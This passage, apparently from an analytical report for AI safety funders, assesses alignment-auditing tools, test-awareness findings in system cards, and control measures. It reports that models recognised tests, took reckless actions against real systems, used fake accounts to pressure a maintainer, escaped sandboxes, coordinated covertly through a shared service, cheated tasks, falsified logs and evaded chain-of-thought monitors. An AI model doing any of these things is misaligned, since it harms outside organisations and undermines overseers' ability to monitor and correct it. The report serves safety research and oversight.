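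A useful tool can therefore look useless when the investigator using it is weak. A human expert or a stronger agent might well have understood the programming clue. AI companies will keep improving agents whether or not safety funders pay for it, so a tool that adds little today could add more in a year even if it stays the same.

### Newer tools

Researchers have also improved on the tools in AuditBench. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new way to steer models towards honesty, which uses new examples to find the steering direction and a different method to apply it. On AuditBench's document-trained models, an agent with this tool found the hidden behaviour about 83% to 91% of the time, against 42% to 44% without steering. This roughly matches the best black-box tool on the same types of model. The original honesty steering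 had made the agent perform worse, so its poor score came from that implementation rather than from steering in general. The reported results don't include the transcript-trained models, on which most tools did poorly.

Another approach is to train a model to report its own flaws. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours, then trained a single add-on, called an introspection adapter, that makes each version describe its behaviour when asked. When the adapter was attached to AuditBench models that weren't used to train it, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool.

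This lead may not be real, because the two papers may not have tested the same models. Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in some of their training data that had taught models to invent messages from the user. They retrained the affected models and reran their experiments, and they now report 58.0% for the best black-box tool.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried their adapter on the models from the two human games. A replica of the model that exploits its reward model reported 16 of its 52 planted habits with the adapter and two without it, but never stated the objective that connected them. The adapter produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0% of replies from Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. This gives some signal where the original auditors had found little, but it is far from a reliable test.

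The adapter worked much less well on behaviours that the model already had before the researchers trained the adapter. In two such cases, the share of replies that described the behaviour fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. This weakness matters for real audits, because a developer who worries about a flaw in its main model has no clean version to start from.

Other researchers try to turn activations into readable English. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes an activation oracle as a copy of the model under study, trained to accept activations alongside ordinary text. Researchers can insert activations from the original model and ask the oracle a question about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that these oracles matched or beat the best earlier interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. But an oracle can fail to report information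 that the activations contain, so an uninformative answer doesn't show that the information is absent.

A natural-language autoencoder describes a model's activations without needing a question. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They asked Qwen questions such as what an essay writer's native language was. It usually answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay, which suggests that the activations held information the model wasn't reporting.

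The descriptions also contain many false statements. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these with a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims, but when they rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. More training did not always produce a better audit tool. Every test score rose at first, but some later fell even as the reconstructions continued to improve. A description that repeats the original text can help reconstruct the activation without giving an auditor any new information. Spending more on computing power won't fix this unless researchers also find a training goal closer to what auditors need.

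White-box tools have done better when auditors can compare a model with an earlier version of itself. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies several tools to models that became broadly misaligned after training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. Natural-language autoencoders and activation oracles both scored well above a black-box agent. A simpler method did better still on average. It reads the difference between the two models' activations and needs no training. Szablewski and colleagues also got their strongest results from comparisons, but they warn that many real models have no obvious earlier version. Developers have old versions of their own models, but comparing against them helps only if they lack the flaw.

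Auditors can sometimes compare two models without white-box access. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected replies from pairs of models to the same 1,000 prompts. In one method, a language model listed the differences and grouped them. In the other, the researchers fed the replies to a separate model with an SAE and looked for features that were active more often in one set. The two methods performed about equally well. Both detected that one model gave dangerous financial advice but missed that another assumed its user was a woman, an assumption that rarely appeared in its replies.

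This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it may seem, because the researchers used the SAE only to read finished text. Neither method examined the activations of the models being compared. Kempf and colleagues think access to those activations might have revealed the assumption about gender.

### How planting a flaw affects the result

All of these tests depend on planted flaws resembling real ones. Szablewski and colleagues examined this by using seven training methods to plant each of three harmless habits in small models of about a billion parameters. The habits included a preference for Italian food and a tendency to mention submarines whenever the military came up. The researchers adjusted the training so that each habit showed up about equally often whichever method they used. The success of white-box tools still varied widely, and no method of planting was consistently the easiest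 to detect.

The most realistic method was to mix the habit into the model's original training data instead of adding it at the end. Models made this way were usually among the hardest for the tools to audit. Activation oracles identified the habit in them only 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained models. Having a fresh model learn the habit from another model's replies also made detection harder, with an average of 16.3%. These numbers come from tiny models with trivial habits, so they don't predict success rates on a frontier system, but they suggest that the usual shortcut of adding a flaw at the end makes white-box tools look better than they are.

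But planting flaws can also make audit tools look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training a flaw into a model often damages it in other ways. They re-examined 80 models that decide whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. The released versions scored 14% lower on general conversation than the model they came from, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from that model's. After Wang and colleagues retrained the models by a gentler method, much of the damage disappeared. A simple white-box tool that reads words off a model's intermediate activity tended to improve most on the models that had recovered most.

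AuditBench's own models seem reasonably intact after retraining. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of them, which kept 95.4% of the original model's ability to follow instructions.

The flaw may also be barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller versions of AuditBench's models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had built on Qwen 3 14B. Only seven showed their supposed behaviour in more than half of their replies to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. The main AuditBench results come from the Llama versions, so this doesn't invalidate them. Still, an auditor who misses a behaviour that a model rarely shows has made a smaller mistake than the score suggests.

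Another uncertainty is that AuditBench's main results all come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. When Szablewski and colleagues repeated their experiments on a second base model, the ranking of planting methods sometimes changed. A funder should want to see results on several base models before concluding that one tool is better than another.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers can avoid the problem of planting flaws by starting with odd behaviour that a model already has. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, sampled models' replies to tens of thousands of prompts and had an AI agent look for anything unexpected. The agent then edited the prompt to find out what caused the behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts to explain code that picks a random number. The code used the names "max" and "min"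 in a misleading way, and when the agent changed them to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

These experiments use questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues showed a conversation to a second agent and asked it whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders or SAEs on the model. None of the three tools improved the predictions.

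The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model than the one in AuditBench, so a weak investigator can't explain this result. The researchers got similar results with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better instructions and settings for each tool, but this made no difference.

They explain that a planted flaw often shows up as something out of place. For example, if a model has been trained to keep a secret word, that word may be active inside the model when nothing in the conversation has mentioned it, so an auditor only has to look for the odd item. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually visible in the prompt. The auditor needs to know which part of the prompt mattered, and the tools rarely showed that. Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them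 in only 0.6% of the cases where there was a real connection.

This is the strongest evidence here against assuming that success on planted flaws will carry over. But the agent had to explain behaviour that someone had already noticed, whereas an alignment auditor has to find behaviour that a model may be hiding. A secret goal might well look out of place, as a secret word does. The researchers also had to ban steering and other interventions, because changing the model's activity would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

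Karvonen and colleagues accept that white-box tools are unnecessary for questions that a simple edit to the prompt can answer. But they still regard the failure as a bad sign for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without saying so.

### From test scores to a budget

Stronger investigators should get more out of a white-box tool, as the missed programming clue suggests, but they may also need it less, so the tool may not become more valuable. Bazzani and Mossing found that Claude Opus 4.8 could work out an author's native language from an essay much better than Qwen could, which left less for the descriptions of activations to add. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They report that Opus could guess the cause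 in every case from a description of the behaviour alone.

A funder needs to know how much white-box tools add to good black-box auditing. AuditBench doesn't measure this because the agent had only one extra tool at a time. The answer could make a large difference to the budget. In the earlier example with a 50% chance that auditing matures, if cheap black-box audits would have removed half of the risk that audit tools remove, the benefit of the white-box tools falls from 60% to 30% and their best share of the budget falls from 50% to 20%.

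However, the opposing team in Taylor and colleagues' experiment defeated black-box auditing by training strong models to imitate a weaker model's answers, so that nothing in the replies looked wrong. Probes did better than black-box methods against those models, despite raising false alarms. White-box tools are most likely to be worth their cost against flaws that don't show in a model's replies, but AuditBench contains few of these, since a third of its audits succeeded with ordinary chat. A more useful experiment for funders would take the flaws that the best black-box tools missed and count how many a white-box tool could find.

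## What audits of released models have found and missed

Audits of models that companies are about to release give more realistic evidence than experiments on model organisms, because the flaws arise from ordinary training instead of being planted. These audits are also much harder to score, because nobody has a full list of the model's flaws. The auditor is usually the developer, which wants to sell the model.

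Much of the public evidence is in system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's cards include enough interpretability results to trace the use of these methods across about a year of models. They cover only one company's tools and models, so a funder shouldn't assume that audits at other laboratories work equally well or badly.

### Tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

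When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it called the model its "most aligned" yet. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested it, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic used white-box methods to investigate whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the company found that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. They also activated when the model read emails that researchers had designed to tempt it into blackmail. This suggested that the model represented the scenario as artificial, but it didn't establish that the representation affected the model's behavior.

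The researchers therefore used steering to suppress the features and reran the tests. The model mentioned much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more often. Anthropic examined the effects in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer automated audits.

The experiment is good evidence that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests. Reading the transcripts could not have shown this, because a model that writes "this looks like a test" might have behaved just as well if it hadn't noticed the test.

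But the experiment did not measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. A feature for suspicious content may also help a model detect real scams, so suppressing it could make the model less careful as well as less able to recognise the test, which would make the new rate of misbehaviour too high. The model might also recognise tests through features that the researchers didn't suppress, which would make the rate too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

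The internal evidence made a good test result less convincing, but it didn't stop the release. This is probably the clearest case in Anthropic's system cards of a white-box method correcting a black-box one.

### Internal evidence in later system cards

Anthropic withheld some results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, from its usual tests of whether a model can be drawn into blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model often wrote that it was being tested, according to a passage of the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Because all the tests were variants of three scenarios, Anthropic assumed that the model also recognised them when it didn't say so, and therefore did not trust the scores. The model's written reasoning was enough to justify this decision.

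In a case described in another card, ordinary testing found that Anthropic's model left concerning information about the company out of its answers. White-box tools then helped researchers investigate the omissions by monitoring the model's features.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model from April 2026, used internal evidence in a similar way. *Overview*, an independent summary by hugobowne, describes a behavioural audit of about 2,300 sessions in which the model improved on nearly all of about 30 measures. Earlier versions had escaped from restricted environments, collected passwords and covered up what they had done. White-box analysis found that representations of positive emotions made the model more impulsive, while those of negative emotions made it more cautious. This partly explains the reckless behaviour, but the auditors already knew about that behaviour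 from the model's actions.

In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology notes that this happened most in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical information. The audit's evidence of good behaviour is therefore weakest in some of the situations that worry safety researchers most.

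Anthropic later found that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic kept its test results and treated the finding as a trend to watch, because it had seen only modest effects on behaviour.

The most consequential example came in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic also offers with stronger safeguards for general use as Claude Fable 5. In the model's card, Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to the earlier Claude Opus 4.8's. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, and its interpretability work indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

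That was useful to know because a model that makes an honest mistake needs a different remedy from one that overrides a boundary it recognises. But it did not change the overall verdict. Anthropic called the level of misaligned behaviour low in its launch announcement. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeated that Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk". Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had attacked real organisations.

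### Claude models that attacked real systems

The attacks happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic eventually identified four incidents, which involved Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model.

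In the case that worried the company most, Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It first spent hundreds of steps looking for an email address and phone number to register with. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database.

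Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it could see was a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this and called the first three incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing.

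Most of the evidence for this change came from black-box experiments. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the original had received from the systems it contacted, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only 1% of its steps.

The researchers also went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, edited the transcript, and let it continue. When they added signs that the network was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time either way, so the doubts it expressed made no measurable difference to its actions.

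Clear instructions did have an effect. When the model was told outright that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came right before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity led it to keep going.

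The internal evidence was much weaker. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Natural-language autoencoders indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 steps where the model explicitly called it a simulation.

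These results might mean that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. But the autoencoders can produce false descriptions, and 44 out of 234 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would produce the same description if the environment really were simulated. The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to questions about its actions, and found stable ones in 4% of the relevant answers. Anthropic notes that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" could simply be an accurate summary of the text, since the model was writing an argument for carrying on.

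Anthropic regards the white-box results as inconclusive on their own. The edited transcripts had already provided fairly strong evidence for the same conclusion, so removing the white-box results would change little.

Internal evidence was no more useful for the other models. The research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. White-box tools found a consistent sign of rationalisation at one point in its transcript. They also found it in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it wouldn't attack a real target but continued anyway, and found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model chose to stop. This comparison makes the result better controlled than the one for Mythos 5, though the numbers are small.

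Opus 4.7 identified the company it was attacking as real, but treated the attack as permitted because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target. The researchers confirmed this explanation by adding a notice that access was not permitted, which cut the rate of any action against the company from about 69% to 23%. They didn't need to look inside the model to find the mistake.

Anthropic says that it trusts a model's written reasoning and answers to questions more than its interpretability results, mainly because researchers have less experience with interpretability. But when the researchers ran one of their monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's references to a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. Without the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An auditor and a monitor that both rely on what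 the model writes can therefore fail in the same case, so a method that examines the model's internals instead would be valuable even if it were only moderately accurate.

### What the audits before release had shown

The audits had found milder versions of the same faults. Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business, and Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for passwords. Anthropic says the incidents were more severe than anything in its earlier cards but not a new kind of failure. It concedes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

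The alignment tests had given one other faint signal. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries and give up on impossible tasks. The version without these exercises did slightly worse in the tests. But the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it, a decision it now considers a mistake.

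Anthropic had also never tested the situation that mattered, a hacking exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. After the incidents, it built new tests that included such exercises and other coding tasks that a model could complete only by getting outside its sandbox, or restricted environment.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
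|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Before release, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 to be about as well behaved as Opus 4.8. In the new hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.8 to do something severely harmful. Black-box testing could find this difference once somebody knew what to test.

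The table also shows that results depend heavily on the choice of test. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models on both measures, but by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave in these runs. However, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in a later set of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox 21% of the time. The two tests measured slightly different things, but the zero in the first was not proof that the model stayed within its limits.

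### Explaining a failure and predicting one

Forensic auditing means explaining a failure after it happens. Anthropic's researchers knew which model had misbehaved, had the full record of its 1,881 actions, and could go straight to action 67, where it committed to the attack. Predictive auditing is done before a failure, so the auditor has none of this information and must either think of a situation in which the model would behave badly or find evidence inside the model that it would.

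A tool can be useful for checking a step that an investigator already suspects but useless for finding problems among millions of ordinary steps. A description that hints at rationalisation is informative in the first case, but in the second, such hints might produce far more false alarms than discoveries.

The incident investigations are therefore weak evidence that white-box tools could have prevented the incidents. A better experiment would be to give auditors the pre-release version of Mythos 5 without telling them about the incident, and record whether they warn of reckless attacks on outsiders. They would also need to audit some better-behaved models, since auditors who give this warning about every model would be right about Mythos 5 even if they couldn't tell it apart from the others.

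Forensic work can still make the next model safer. Anthropic resumed training Mythos 5 from a partway point, with more of the exercises it had left out. The average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 for the retrained model and 4.1 for the released one, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. However, the company did not find a single root cause, and its methods were comparing training runs and testing behaviour.

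### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In July, AI models took unsanctioned actions during a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports such actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports them in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

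AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the problem on 28 July after noticing unusual data transfers out of its systems. The institute had been testing the models' capabilities, and it learned about their inclinations through network monitoring. It told The Record that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity.

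Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real. On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* summarises the main findings. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even after repeated statements that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. It often acknowledged that it could cause harm and then went ahead.

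This makes one of Anthropic's September findings less reassuring. In the PyPI case, a single unambiguous statement was enough to stop the original attack. The two experiments used different transcripts and wording, so they don't contradict each other, but a developer couldn't count on such a warning to stop the model.

The investigators also disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's own results are consistent with both explanations. In its simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that misbehaves when it thinks its surroundings are simulated may be safe in real use, or it may persuade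 itself that real systems are fake, as Mythos 5 did.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Across the same 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 went outside its sandbox 39% of the time and Mythos 5.2 did so 3.1% of the time. But Help Net Security reports that the new models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's evidence for its assessment included interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing, so it is difficult to tell how much interpretability supports it.

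White-box tools may be most useful for telling whether a model has improved or has just become better at spotting tests. One way might be to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

### Review by outsiders

An outside reviewer can catch mistakes that a developer overlooks or would prefer not to find. Anthropic originally searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and found three. It did not discover until August that the search had skipped some transcripts, when it was collecting material for a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A fourth incident was in those transcripts. Preparing for the review exposed the omission before METR had begun its work.

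Anthropic then signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from before or after the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This is much more access than an outside tester usually needs to run a set of prompts, and it would let METR check Anthropic's account of events as well as its conclusions.

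Outsiders normally need the developer's consent to test a model before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, even though its tests of Mythos 5 had revealed some of the worst behaviour on record. AISI did test the 5.2 models, as did METR and a company called Frontier Design. A developer that chooses its reviewers for each model can leave out, deliberately or not, the one most likely to find a problem.

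The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk of misalignment is still low. Anthropic supports this claim by starting from its argument for the previous model and explaining what has changed. The blogger likes this approach but worries that the company will dismiss each change as too small to matter and keep repeating the argument after it has stopped being convincing. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes from Mythos Preview that testing before release can no longer be the main safeguard, and it wants more emphasis on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

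### What can be inferred without a count of missed flaws

A list of discovered flaws shows that audits can find some natural flaws, which is the lowest of the three levels of maturity, but it doesn't give a detection rate. If Anthropic's next card lists twice as many problems, the auditors may have improved or the model may be worse.

Searching again with a different method gives some idea of what the first search missed. After the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

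Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still catch all four one time in sixteen, if its misses were independent. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the scan, so they were probably easier to catch than an unfamiliar kind would be.

Auditors could estimate how many flaws they have missed by using a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose a developer finds 12 flaws in a model, an outside team working separately finds 10, and six are on both lists. The outside team found half of the flaws the developer found. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. The two teams have found 16 of these, so about four remain undiscovered.

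This estimate requires the two teams to find flaws independently. If both use the same investigator agent, they will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. If the overlap were nine instead of six, the estimated total would fall to about 13, which is the number of distinct flaws already on the two lists, so the audit would look complete even though the hard flaws remained. The estimate also leaves out any flaw that no current method can detect. A small overlap is therefore good evidence that many flaws remain, but a large one could mean either that few remain or that both teams missed the same ones.

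## How control, governance and capability limits have performed

Hedges are supposed to limit the damage when an audit misses a flaw, as Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5 did. A funder needs to know whether hedges have worked when needed, and whether they themselves depend on auditing.

### What control costs

Control spares an operator from having to establish what a model wants. The operator pays for this in usefulness, computing power and staff time.

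An agent that can't reach the internet can't look things up or download software it needs, so operators make exceptions. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI set the restrictions on its research agents by balancing security against utility, based on how it understood the threat then. Monitoring takes a lot of compute because a second AI model has to read what the first one writes and does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all outside use of the model with tools.

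Checking a monitor's false alarms can take a lot of staff time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory's agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. Staff then have about 1,000 false alarms to check every day. At half an hour each, that takes 500 hours, enough work for more than 60 full-time employees. A less sensitive monitor would take less staff time but would miss more real attacks.

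These drawbacks give developers a reason to use control only where they expect trouble. OpenAI had its strongest protections on the products it sold, and the worst control failure of 2026 happened in an internal test that lacked them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

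OpenAI relied on containment instead, running each agent in its own sandbox without direct internet access. It intended the agents to have no contact with one another. They could still install software through a shared internal service that fetched packages for them. The agents used this service to post messages to one another, then used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

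The agents were trying to pass the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Many agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check their methods. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

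Some agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and refused to take part, but others joined despite recognising this. One agent hesitated until another posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded the service until it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders who handled the crash did not know what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*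 (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

Hugging Face discovered the attack first and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face did not know at the time whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

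OpenAI's security tool raised another alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about suspicious activity inside the company's network. Staff began shutting down the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine in a research cluster. On 20 July the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored outside the company, and finally connected the two incidents.

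Containment failed outright, but detection did better than the outcome suggests. Staff knew about the message board two weeks before the attack but had no rule requiring them to stop the test. No advance in interpretability would have supplied one. A funder looking for cheap improvements in control should therefore consider who may shut down an experiment, and how quickly.

OpenAI also had tools that it wasn't using. It did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on these tests. The company says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors, which makes this attack easier to catch than a new one. OpenAI also found that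 the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

The agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions so that the scoring program would not detect the cheating. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters for every monitor because monitoring depends on accurate records.

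OpenAI has since put several independent barriers around risky research, so that a single failure doesn't give a model access to the internet. Chain-of-thought monitors must now run on all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Sol is an earlier OpenAI model that played a smaller part in the attack. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alarms is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

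The plan also includes alignment audits, to find kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests don't cover. Control can depend on auditing even when the barriers themselves do not. OpenAI had chosen its restrictions based on what it thought its models could and would do, which alignment audits are partly meant to establish. When it later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent and unauthorised communication more serious. An audit of those transcripts in June might have led to tighter restrictions in July. To do without this information, an operator has to assume the worst about every model and apply the full set of controls everywhere.

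### Less revealing chains of thought

Chain-of-thought monitoring works only as long as models write down the reasoning behind their actions. GPT-6 Astra does this less than its predecessor, and its system card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

OpenAI checked how much incriminating information Astra's reasoning contained when the model misbehaved in ordinary conditions. It contained less than the reasoning of earlier models, according to the part of the card reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, where researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

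OpenAI gives reasons not to be too alarmed. The clearest evasion occurred when researchers had told the model to evade. The researchers found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary text, so evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

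The last comparison is weaker than it looks if the flags depend even partly on what the model writes in its chain of thought. Suppose both models misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's because Astra's reasoning showed less evidence of it. Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. To rule this out, OpenAI needs a measure of misbehaviour that doesn't rely on the chain of thought.

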